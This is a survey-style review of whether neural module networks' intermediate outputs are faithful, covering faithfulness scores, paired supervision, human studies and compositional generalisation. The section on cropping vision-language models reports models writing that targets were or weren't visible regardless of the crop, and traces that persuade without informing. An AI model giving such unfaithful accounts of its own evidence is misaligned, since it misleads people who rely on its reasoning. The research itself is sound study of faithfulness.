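Attention over the passage adds up to 1, so even a perfect output can't score zero when there are several spans. The lowest possible score is 0 for one span, 3.30 for three and 8.05 for five. A score of 6 could therefore be poor for a question with one span, but it is impossible to reach for a question with five. The averages below are useful for comparing networks, but they don't show much about how close any network is to perfect.

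| Training on DROP | Answer F1 | All modules | find | filter | find-num and find-date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layouts, with extract-answer | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| No layouts, without extract-answer | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Layouts only | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 13.0 |
| Layouts, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Layouts and module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 7.6 |

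Supervising module outputs improved the overall score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better). The labels came from the same rules of thumb as before and covered only find-num and find-date, but find and filter improved as well. For example, find-num can't output the lengths of all the field goals if find marks only one. The answer score rose only from 65.3 to 65.7, so answers alone would have shown little benefit from this supervision.

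The first two rows show the effect of extract-answer, a module that predicts the answer directly from the passage, skipping the intermediate steps. When the parser chooses it, the other modules get no training on that question, and the shared language model learns to do the reasoning internally, where it can't be read. Removing the module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but lowered the answer score by 2.7 points. Gupta and colleagues had predicted this kind of problem a year earlier, arguing that a black-box module makes it harder for a network to use its readable modules even where these would be enough.

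In the table, the network trained without layouts or an extract-answer module scored 6.9, much better than the 11.2 of the network trained with layouts. This difference remains unexplained. Correct layouts evidently don't ensure correct modules, and they may not help.

### Did removing the sorting modules hurt?

Subramanian and colleagues argue that when a module is missing, the other modules have to perform its task too. Without find-max-num, the layout for the longest touchdown shrinks to find[touchdown], and find has to pick out the longest touchdown by itself. They report that when they removed the sorting and comparison modules, faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4".

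Lower scores are better, so the 8.4 of the network without sorting modules is worse than the 6.5 of the network with supervised module outputs, but better than the 11.2 of the network with layouts only. The table doesn't state whether the network without sorting modules had supervised outputs. If it did, removing those modules made the remaining ones less faithful, as claimed. Otherwise, removing them made the remaining ones more faithful, which is the opposite of the claim. The drop in the answer score, to 63.8, is consistent with either case.

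The paper also gives an example in which find[touchdown run], trained without sorting modules, missed one of the touchdown runs in a passage. This illustrates the proposed mechanism, but one example isn't enough to choose between the two readings. Although the argument is sensible, the published numbers don't show whether it is right.

### The field goals that find left out

The find module can select the maximum itself even when find-max-num is present. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, observed that in questions about the longest field goal, find marked only the longest one. The find-max-num module then received a single field goal and passed it on. Because the answer was right, training did not correct find. The error showed up in questions such as "How many field goals were scored?", where find needs to mark all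 of them.

The leak through the words makes this possible here too, because BERT gives find a different vector for "field goal" in each question.

To fix this, the researchers paired questions about the same passage that share a step, and penalised find for giving different outputs to the two. If p and q are the two attention distributions, the penalty is KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when p and q are identical. This method doesn't require the correct output or even the answer to the second question, so the researchers could generate partners such as "What were the field goals?" from a template.

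On a set of questions about maximum, minimum and count, they varied which types had partners.

| Question types with partners | Answer F1 on counting | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Maximum and minimum | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Maximum and count | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 58.8 | 25.9 |

With only maximum and count questions as partners, the find module could satisfy the consistency penalty by marking just the longest field goal in the made-up question too. Once minimum questions were added, its output for the made-up question had to match its outputs for both the longest and the shortest field goal, so marking all the field goals became the easiest way to be consistent. As the earlier point about identifiability implies, consistency helps only when the other questions rule out the shortcut.

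On a larger part of DROP, pairing improved the overall faithfulness score from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better) and the answer score from 70.3 to 73.5. One module, project (a later name for relocate), got slightly worse, from 0.9 to 1.4. The overall faithfulness scores can't be compared with the 2020 scores of 11.2 and 6.5, although they use the same annotations. The 46.3 is higher than the score of any group of modules in the same network, so the 2021 paper must have combined the scores differently.

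### Do faithful modules generalise better?

If the `find` module really finds dogs, it should still do so in new layouts, whereas a module that has learned to do part of neighbouring modules' tasks should fail there. The evidence for these predictions is mixed.

Subramanian and colleagues split NLVR2 in three ways to test how well the networks generalised. In the first split, the networks were trained on short layouts and tested on long ones. In the second, they were trained on layouts with at most one filter module and tested on layouts with two or more. In the third, they were trained on filter and with-relation in separate layouts and tested on layouts that combined them. More faithful networks did not generalise better, and Layer-count, which had the least faithful modules, tended to generalise best.

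The result on DROP was very different. Networks were trained on questions involving "maximum" and "greater than", then tested on questions involving "minimum" and "less than", with correct layouts throughout. Their answer score was 32.3 without supervision of the module outputs and 78.3 with it.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two tests depend on intermediate outputs. On DROP, the maximum and minimum are fixed calculations on find-num's output, so if find-num has learned to output only the largest number, find-min-num returns that number as the smallest. On NLVR2, layer-count need not rely on a bad map, because it also receives the image. An unfaithful module is harmful only if the next module has no other source of information. Another reason for caution is that even the most faithful image network had an F1 of only 0.47, so the NLVR2 experiments never tested a network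 whose modules mostly did their named tasks.

The 2021 study by Gupta and colleagues is consistent with the DROP result. They held out whole families of layouts from training. With correct layouts supplied at test time, pairing raised the answer score from 42.1 to 54.7 on complex arithmetic and from 59.7 to 71.5 on questions that filter before taking a maximum or minimum. They note that these test sets are quite small.

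### What the labels measure

Annotators found it hard to draw boxes around water, grass or the ground, which partly explains the low scores for such words. Small objects cause a similar problem. The correct boxes for relocate cover 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for find, and even if relocate always chose the best of the detector's boxes, it would score only 0.75. Its low scores therefore reflect the detector's errors as well as its own.

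Scores for find also vary widely between words. The frequent word "dogs" scored 0.71, while "barbell" scored 0.29, "roll of toilet paper" 0.22 and "safety pin" 0.05. The average of 0.52 therefore doesn't measure how reliable find is on any particular question.

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the scoring in three other ways.

| Scoring | Layer-count | Best version | Attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
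| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| All boxes pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over each use of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, near misses not penalised | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Layer-count ranks last and the combined remedies rank first every time, so the ranking is reliable even though the scores themselves aren't. When the boxes are pooled, only 7% of those that Layer-count's modules marked were correct.

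The samples are small, but the gap between Layer-count and the best version is too large to come from an unlucky choice of examples. The researchers ran 100,000 trials in which they randomly swapped the two networks' scores on each example, and fewer than one trial in a thousand produced a gap this large. This test doesn't show how much the scores would change if someone trained the same networks again from different starting weights.

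Some of the correct layouts are also clumsy. For "The right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended", the layout finds the brown dog twice and then relates the dog to its own tongue. If a module produces strange output in such a layout, the problem may come from the layout rather than the module.

### Does the next step use the output?

Even if a module's output matches the labels perfectly, it may not affect the answer. Suppose find[dogs] marks both dogs exactly, but count gets their number from the image features. The map would be correct but wouldn't explain the answer, because a different map would have led to the same answer. This can happen with Layer-count but not with Sum-count, which just sums the map.

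One way to find out is to change an intermediate output and see whether the answer changes as it should. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) does this with language models that fill in an intermediate structure, such as a marking rubric, before they give a decision. It uses only tasks where a fixed rule turns the structure into the decision, for example by adding up the points on the rubric, so each edit implies one correct decision. When the model fills in the rubric wrongly, the experimenters correct it and ask for the decision again. A model that relies on its rubric should then change its decision to match.

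Experimenters can also disable the module itself, as *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) does in networks trained by reinforcement learning to navigate. Driving a module's parameters to strongly negative values inhibited movement along one axis, which suggests that the module controlled that axis. In one network, this reduced the reward by 36% on average. Reversing the module's parameters, which made its signal misleading instead of removing it, reduced the reward by 73%.

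The most detailed recent tests concern vision-language models that crop and enlarge part of a picture before they answer. One large network writes the reasoning, requests the crop and reads it, so these aren't module networks. But the crop is an intermediate output with a stated purpose, and designers claim that it shows people what the answer is based on, as they do for attention maps.

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, first checked the crops against the question, much as the 2020 test checked attention maps. They tested two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on V*, a benchmark that asks about small objects in large photographs. For each correct answer, another model judged whether any of the crops showed an object the question asked about. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's, and the rest came with crops of the wrong place.

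In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) took the same two models and replaced each crop with one from a different part of the picture, with almost no overlap, leaving the written reasoning unchanged. Accuracy on V* hardly changed. It changed far more when they kept the original crops and inserted mistakes into the written reasoning. They describe this as a diagnostic probe, not strict proof of cause. Average accuracy would also stay the same if the new crops corrected as many answers as they made wrong. Still, the result makes it hard to regard the crops as the evidence for the answers.

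In response to their finding, Hou and colleagues trained a new model, CodeV, with an extra reward for crops that contain useful evidence, which is similar to supervising module outputs. CodeV's correct answers came with relevant crops much more often. A later test shows what this kind of supervision can miss. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) secretly replaced each model's first crop with either one centred on the target or a random one that didn't contain it, then read what the model wrote next.

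| Model | Denied seeing a target that was there | Claimed to see a target that wasn't there |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTwI (Zhao and colleagues' model) | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes wrote that the target was visible almost regardless of what the crop showed. CodeV almost always wrote that it was not visible, although it had been rewarded in training for cropping the right place. When Zhao and colleagues left CodeV's own first crops in place, it still described 84.1% of the targets they contained as not visible. A check of the crops alone would have given CodeV a good score, even though it misread them in the next step. The test measures what a model writes about a crop, which may differ from what its answer depends on, so it complements the swaps by Liu and colleagues.

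Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions cause the problem. As they retrained DeepEyes, its accuracy on V* without cropping rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of false claims rose from 51.7% to 100%. As the model needed the crops less, training on answers did less to teach it to read them. The researchers trained FaithTwI on questions for which a correct crop still improved the current model's answers, and reselected the questions as the model improved. They did not label the reasoning itself. FaithTwI judged correctly whether the target was present in 94.5% of the replaced crops, and it answered 90.1% of the V* questions correctly, compared with 78.5% for the model it started from.

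## Can people use the intermediate outputs to understand and predict errors?

People who use a module network usually have no correct labels for its modules' outputs. They have only the trace, which consists of the layout for one question and the intermediate outputs of its modules. They can tell whether a trace is easy to follow by reading it, but they can't tell from the trace alone whether it shows the steps that actually led to the answer.

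A trace can be easy to follow but misleading. For the question "What colour is the cube left of the sphere?" and a picture of a sphere with a red cube to its left, the trace shows a map marking the sphere, a map marking the cube, and the answer "red". But the module that should move from the sphere to the cube may have learned to ignore the first map and mark every cube in the picture. With only one cube, its output is the same, even though the sphere had no effect on the answer. Adding a second cube to the right of the sphere would reveal the problem, because the module would mark both. Conversely, the blocks of features in Johnson and colleagues' 2017 system are exactly what one module passed to the next, but nobody can read them.

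### The human evaluation of Stack-NMN

Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that earlier papers had called module networks interpretable without testing this on people. They compared their own network, Stack-NMN, with MAC. Stack-NMN runs every module and averages the results, while MAC repeats one general-purpose unit for 12 steps. Both networks attend to words and image regions at every step, so people could inspect them in similar ways.

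The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who received $0.50 per example. At each step they saw the most heavily attended words and the attention map over the image. For Stack-NMN, they also saw the name of the module with the highest weight. They did two tasks with questions from CLEVR:

- **Clarity.** The workers saw 200 examples from each network, including its final answer, and rated how clear the steps were from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear).
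- **Predicting errors.** The workers saw 100 examples that each network had answered correctly and 100 that it had answered wrongly. With the answer hidden, they predicted whether it was right. Guessing would give 50%.

| Network | Clarity | Correct predictions | 95% confidence interval | Network's accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% | 96.5% |
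| Stack-NMN without expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% | 98.9% |

The workers found both versions of Stack-NMN much clearer than MAC. The module names may have helped, but MAC's traces were also longer on average, and longer traces are harder to follow regardless of what the steps are.

The evidence on predicting errors is much weaker. The workers judged 125 of 200 examples correctly for Stack-NMN without expert layouts, 113 for MAC and 109 for Stack-NMN with expert layouts. Guessing would get about 100 right. Only the result for Stack-NMN without expert layouts is clearly better than that, and its lead over MAC is small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that named modules help people predict errors. Hu and colleagues don't state how many workers took part, and if a few people judged many examples each, the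 results are less certain than the intervals suggest.

People were worst at predicting the errors of the version with the clearest traces, which was trained on expert layouts. Hu and colleagues suspect that this training teaches a network to produce an "intuitive" layout that may not be how it solves the problem, in which case the trace would be clear but wouldn't reflect the computation. But the gap between the two versions could also be due to chance. The version trained on expert layouts also makes half as many errors, so the ones that remain may be harder to spot.

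Even 62.5% accuracy would be of limited practical value. In ordinary use, the version without expert layouts would get 70 of every 1,000 answers wrong. If people were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, they would flag 44 of the 70 wrong answers as wrong, but also 349 of the 930 right ones.

### Diagnosing one wrong answer

Finding the cause of a known error is a different task from predicting one. Suppose a picture shows a large black dog, a small black dog, a brown dog and a black cat. Asked how many black dogs there are, a network answers 1 instead of 2. Its count module adds up the weights it receives and rounds the total. The following diagnosis uses invented weights.

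1. **Check the layout.** The layout is `count(filter[black](find[dog]))`, which has the right modules in the right order, so the layout predictor isn't at fault.
2. **Check the first map.** The find[dog] module should mark three dogs, but it gives the small one a weight of only 0.2.
3. **Check the later modules against the inputs they received.** The filter[black] module correctly removes the brown dog, and it can't restore a dog that find[dog] missed. The weights add up to 1.3, which count correctly rounds to 1.
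4. **Correct the suspect output and run the remaining modules again.** If the small dog gets 0.9 from find[dog], the total rises to 1.9 and the answer becomes 2, which confirms that find[dog] caused the error.

The lower half of the table shows a network in which find[dog] has learned to pick out black dogs by itself and filter[black] passes on its input unchanged.

| | Large black dog | Small black dog | Brown dog | Black cat | Answer |
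|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate steps** | | | | | |
| find[dog] | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| filter[black] | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| filter[black] after find[dog] is corrected | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| **Merged steps** | | | | | |
| find[dog] | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| filter[black] | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| filter[black] after find[dog] is corrected | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 |

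Both networks give the same wrong answer, but in the merged one the diagnosis fails at the second step. The find[dog] module gives the small black dog a low weight, and the map doesn't show whether the module failed to recognise the dog or the colour, so a developer can't tell whether to add training pictures of small dogs or of black fur in poor light. Correcting the map doesn't fix the answer either. When find[dog] marks all three dogs, as its name implies it should, filter[black] keeps the brown one and the answer becomes 3.

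Stack-NMN deliberately combines some steps in its all-purpose Answer module. If the attention map is right but the number is wrong, the trace doesn't show what went wrong inside that module.

Visual programs, which call ready-made vision models, can be easier to check because many of their steps output words. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) includes a program meant to identify what a person holding a microphone was doing. The correct answer was "sitting", but the program failed at its fourth step, where a question-answering model gave the wrong activity.

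Checking only wrong answers misses some faulty steps. In a CLEVR example from *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025), a system misjudged the size of an object but still answered correctly, because the program happened to ignore that object.

### Traces of questions about text

In *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) examined traces without human judges. They adapted Stack-NMN to HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from two documents. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A Find module should first identify Shirley Temple, the "bridge entity" that connects the documents, and a Relocate module should then find her position. Questions that compare two people or things end with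 a Compare module instead.

Jiang and Bansal first looked at which words of the question the network attended to at each step. In the four examples they show, chosen at random from the first ten in the development set, the network attended to the parts of the question in a sensible order. These examples are a useful illustration, but four are too few to tell how often the order is right.

They also compared the network's layouts with expert layouts, which matched for up to 99.9% of questions with a bridge entity and 68.6% of yes-or-no comparisons. A version built on BERT matched for 96.9% of the yes-or-no comparisons. Every bridge question has the same expert layout, so recognising the type of question is enough to match it, which makes these figures less impressive. The researchers had also trained the layout predictor on the development set used for this comparison, but only on answers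 and bridge entities, not on expert layouts.

Finally, they claim that the intermediate module finds the bridge entity, but they describe examples without reporting how often it succeeds. They had also trained the first Find module to select this entity, using a rule that looks for the title of one document in the text of the other. Any success therefore reflects direct training on the intermediate output as well as training on answers.

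Two of their other experiments give evidence on whether the network needs the steps it displays. When they removed the Compare module, the share of comparison questions answered exactly right fell only from 51.2% to 49.8%, so the network could answer nearly as many of these questions without a separate comparison step. When they added misleading documents to defeat one-step shortcuts, the module network lost 5.4 points and a network without modules lost 9.1. This suggests that the module network relied less on such shortcuts, but it doesn't show what each module did.

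### Better decisions or only more confidence?

The closest large user study from 2025 or 2026 tested concept bottleneck models, which first detect a few named features and then predict a label from those features alone. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) asked 363 people to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 people to identify which of two sparrow species was in a photograph. The bird model used six features, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Each person judged ten items, and those with AI support saw a model that was right on eight of them.

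| What people saw | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| The label and the detected features | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with features they could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the features as well as the label raised their accuracy by at most a few points, and these differences weren't statistically significant. The features helped more when the email model was wrong. People who saw the features but couldn't change them classified 68% of those emails correctly, while people who saw only the label classified 55% correctly. There was no such significant difference for birds.

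Seeing the features didn't make people more confident without also making them more accurate. For emails, confidence was about the same in all groups. For birds, people who could change the features were more confident than people without AI support, but not significantly more confident than people who saw only the label.

This is moderately encouraging for readable intermediate outputs, but module networks may not meet the conditions that made it possible. Bogani and colleagues trained the model to detect the features from labelled examples, and its prediction depended only on those features.

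Studies of the written reasoning of language models are less encouraging. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the other two columns.

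| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are persuasive but not informative, because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. The table only partly supports this. With a full trace, people accepted many more right answers but hardly any more wrong ones, and they judged as accurately overall as people who saw arguments for and against. Still, the trace didn't help them reject wrong answers, more than half of which they accepted. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so small differences between groups may be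 due to chance.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to which traces help them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, inserted single errors into correct reasoning and asked 50 people to find them. The most popular format, which begins with an explicit plan, received 26% of the votes, but people found the faulty step in 57.1% of its flawed traces and raised false alarms in 19.2% of its correct ones. With plain step-by-step reasoning, which received 22% of the votes, they found 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms in 7.7% of the correct traces. With a format that splits the problem into smaller problems, much as a layout does, they found 90.5% of the errors but had the highest false-alarm rate, 20.8%. Each person judged each format only once, so a few different responses could noticeably change these rates.

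Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw reasoning. They judged 16 correctly with one kind of diagram and 17 with another. Some said the diagrams made them more confident. The questions were easy, so there was little room for improvement. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

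### Correcting the steps

To correct a trace, people have to notice the mistake and supply the right correction. In the bird study, participants changed 33% of the features the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For emails, where features such as "time pressure" are more subjective, the figures were 22% and 9%. People were more likely to change wrong features than right ones, but they left most of the mistakes alone, and about a third of those who could make changes never did.

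Corrections were associated with better decisions about birds but not about emails. People classified 88% of the birds correctly when they had changed at least one feature and 79% when they hadn't. After Bogani and colleagues excluded those who never changed anything, the interactive group's accuracy was 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the label, a difference that was just statistically significant. But the people who chose to interact may also have been more careful. They gave lower ratings than people who saw only the label when asked whether the model could outperform a human novice, perhaps because they had noticed more of its mistakes.

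By contrast, in *Vis-CoT* (2025), where people corrected steps in a diagram of a language model's reasoning, average trust was 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for ordinary written reasoning. Answers also became more accurate, so the extra trust had some basis. But a trust rating doesn't show whether people can tell which answers are still wrong.

Correcting programs has also produced measurable improvements. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system physical activities by demonstrating and describing them, then inspected and corrected the programs it wrote. The programs became 16.68% more complete on average, though most participants had time for only one round of corrections. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), which works with images, some programs wrongly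 treated the colours red and gold as relevant. Removing those two properties from the available list improved performance by 13.3%. The researchers made this change themselves, so the result doesn't show that other users would have found the problem.

Corrections can be wrong too. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes a study in which people taught an image-search program by selecting the objects it should return. One task depended on the positions of bicycles and people, and one picture contained a small, partly hidden bicycle. One participant selected nothing in that picture, and another selected two wrong objects.

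## Do modules keep their function in combinations they were not trained on?

A module with a stable function should keep performing it in combinations that never occurred in training. Researchers test this by leaving some combinations out of the training data and testing the network on them. They use "systematic generalisation" to mean answering correctly on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training.

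Testing modules in new combinations can expose faults that ordinary accuracy does not reveal. For example, the network that learned "dog" and "black" only from "Is there a black dog?" swapped the two modules' jobs, so its find[dog] module marks black things. If it also has a working filter[brown] module and is asked "Is there a brown dog?" about a picture of a brown dog, filter[brown] removes everything find[dog] marked, and the network wrongly answers "no".

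Passing a test on new combinations is only indirect evidence of what each module does. If every module that locates a letter marks its position with left and right swapped, and the "left of" module has learned to read mirrored maps, every combination gives the right answer even though most of the maps mark the wrong place. Failure is also ambiguous, because the layout predictor may have chosen the wrong modules. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic internal representation. In the 2020 faithfulness test on photographs, the networks with the least faithful modules tended to generalise best.

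### One partner per character

Bahdanau and colleagues designed SQOOP to control how many combinations a network is trained on. Each picture is 64 pixels square and contains five characters from a set of 36 letters and digits. A question such as "Is A left of B?" combines two different characters with one of four relations, which makes 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. Both characters are always in the picture. When the answer is "no", the picture has A to the left of some other character and some other character to the left of B, so a network can't succeed by checking only half the question.

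In training, each first character has only k partners, so there are 36 × 4 × k training questions. When k is 1, there are 144, and the other 4,896 questions form the test. Every training set has a million examples, which gives almost 7,000 pictures per question when k is 1, so a network that fails has seen enough pictures but too few combinations.

When each first character has only one partner, it determines the second character. If A only occurs with B, a module that receives the word "A" can mark both characters without causing any wrong answers in training. Because the partners are random, an average of about 13 of the 36 characters never appear in second place. To handle them there, the network has to reuse what it learned from seeing them in first place.

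The module networks in this experiment had three modules, one for each word of the question, connected in one of two ways:

```
tree:    relation[left of]( object[A](image), object[B](image) )
chain:   relation[left of]( object[B]( object[A](image) ) )
```

The names "object" and "relation" are only for illustration. Bahdanau and colleagues gave all three modules the same generic design, and the modules differed only in the word they received and in their inputs. They tried two designs. In Find, all modules share their main weights and the word only rescales the features. In Residual, the word determines all the weights.

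With one partner, trees of both kinds were almost perfect. FiLM, a general network in which the question rescales the image features at several layers, got 34.73% of the answers wrong, and MAC, the network that repeats one general-purpose unit, got 13.67% wrong. Both got under 1% wrong when training covered all the pairs. Chains did barely better than guessing on new pairs and failed badly even with 18 partners, although they too learned the task easily when training covered every pair. Dividing a network into modules was therefore not enough to make it work on new pairs.

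The chain probably failed because object[A] has to pass on everything the next module will need, but its output cannot depend on which character comes next. If A appears only with B in training, passing on B's position is enough. When a test question pairs A with C, the next module may then receive nothing about C. Five chains that Bahdanau and colleagues trained in the same way hardly agreed on the test questions, which suggests that their answers were close to random. When every module in the chain also received the image, performance rose to about the level of MAC and FiLM.

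MAC's average error combines two kinds of outcome. In 3 of 15 training runs, the error was only about 0.5%, and in those runs one unit had learned to focus on the first character and another on the second. MAC can evidently learn the same separation as the tree, but nothing makes it do so. The error fell as units were added, from 28.67% with one unit to 13.67% with the standard 12 and 9.11% with 24.

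The tree's near-perfect score is strong evidence that a module's contribution doesn't depend on which other modules it is combined with. It is much weaker evidence of what that contribution is, because the modules exchanged blocks of features instead of attention maps, and the experiment measured only the answers.

### When the structure has to be learned

The researchers had specified the tree's layout and the word each module used. They then tested whether training could find either by itself.

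For the layout, the network held both a tree and a chain and learned a probability p for the tree. Its answer was the average of the two:

`P(yes) = p × P(yes | tree) + (1 − p) × P(yes | chain)`

The table shows averages over five runs for each starting value of p.

| Module design | Starting p | Final p, 1 partner | Error, 1 partner | Final p, 18 partners | Error, 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
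| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.89% | 0.59 | 3.99% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.64% | 0.99 | 0.19% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.16% | 1.00 | 0.12% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.54% | 0.02 | 5.11% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.78% | 1.00 | 0.17% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.41% | 1.00 | 0.11% |

The layout a network ended with depended mostly on the probability it initially gave the tree. Networks that began at 0.1 usually stayed with the chain, although only the tree generalises. The identifiability problem applies to layouts too, because a chain can also fit the 144 training questions, so the answers give little reason to prefer a tree. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even 0.1 is generous, since a realistic task has exponentially many layouts and the right one would rarely start with so high a probability. Puzzlingly, with 18 partners, the Find networks that ended as chains made only 5.11% errors,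 although networks built as chains from the start failed in that setting. The early share of trees may have shaped their modules, but that is a guess.

The Residual networks that started at 0.5 generalised well with one partner and never settled on a layout. Bahdanau and colleagues ran the two halves separately and found that the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. Averaging them still gives the right answer because a confident tree outweighs the chain. If the tree's weight p is 0.56 and the tree gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, the tree alone contributes 0.56 × 0.98 = 0.55, so the answer is right whatever the chain does. However, the networks were less confident. Their average loss was 0.27, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.76 for the right answer, compared with 0.97 for the networks that started at 0.9. The same modules kept their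 function in the tree but lost it in the chain, and this was almost impossible to detect from the accuracy of the whole network.

In the other experiment, the layout was always a tree, but each Find module received a weighted average of the three words, with learned weights.

| Partners | Error with learned word weights | Error of MAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.19% | 13.67% |
| 2 | 2.82% | 9.21% |
| 18 | 0.16% | 0.53% |

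Adding a second partner greatly improved the results. Nine of the ten runs with two partners were almost perfect, and the tenth, with an error of 26%, accounts for most of the average error. MAC succeeded in only one run out of ten. With one partner, a module that should look for B can put its weight on "A" instead, since "A" always implies the same partner, but this doesn't work with two.

To check this, the researchers measured how cleanly the two object words were divided between the two lower modules:

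`κ = min over both object words of ( max over both modules of  a_word / (1 − a_relation) )`

Here a_word is the weight a module gives to an object word, and a_relation is its weight for the relation. Suppose one module has weights of 0.5 for "A", 0.1 for "B" and 0.4 for "left of", and the other has 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The best share for "A" is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, the best share for "B" is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, and κ is the smaller of the two, 0.67. κ is 1 when the division is perfect and 0 when both modules ignore "B". With one partner, only runs with a high κ generalised well, but with two partners, many runs generalised well with a κ of about 0.6.

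The division by 1 − a_relation is there because the lower modules kept considerable weight on the relation word, even in successful runs. A module that should only locate A therefore also received "left of" or "above" as input, and may have used it. So the network could generalise well to new pairs of characters even when its modules received more than the word for their own subtask.

### Familiar phrases in new places

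SQOOP has one kind of question and three steps. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to CLEVR, whose questions are longer and more varied. CLEVR never puts matching phrases, such as "the same size as the brown cube", in comparisons or joins them with "and" or "or", although it does both with spatial phrases, such as "left of the brown cube". *CLOSURE* contains seven sets of 3,600 test questions that put matching phrases where CLEVR has only spatial ones. The pictures and the individual steps are all familiar.

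The table compares MAC with two module networks. Tensor-NMN uses the modules of Justin Johnson and colleagues' 2017 system, which pass on blocks of features. Vector-NMN is the researchers' own design. Both module networks were trained on CLEVR with the correct layouts, and the columns marked "correct" show results when they were also given the correct layouts in the test.

| New combination | Tensor-NMN, correct layout | Vector-NMN, correct layout | Vector-NMN, predicted layout | MAC |
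|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial phrase inside a matching one | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Matching phrase inside a spatial one | 79.3% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 76.8% |
| Matching phrase in a comparison | 90.7% | 98.5% | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| The same, with a spatial phrase as well | 91.2% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 66.2% |
| Matching phrase after "or" | 44.8% | 91.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% |
| Spatial "or" matching phrase | 47.9% | 88.6% | 47.4% | 70.4% |
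| Spatial "and" matching phrase | 64.9% | 86.3% | 32.5% | 63.7% |

All of these networks scored between 90% and 99% on the most similar questions from CLEVR itself. The answers to the "or" questions are 1, 2 or 3 in equal proportions, so guessing would score about 33%, and Tensor-NMN was not far above that.

The first column matters most for modules. Tensor-NMN failed even with the right modules in the right order, so its modules had adapted to the ones they were connected to in training. Yet a tree of very similar modules was almost perfect on SQOOP. Bahdanau and colleagues do not determine the cause of this discrepancy.

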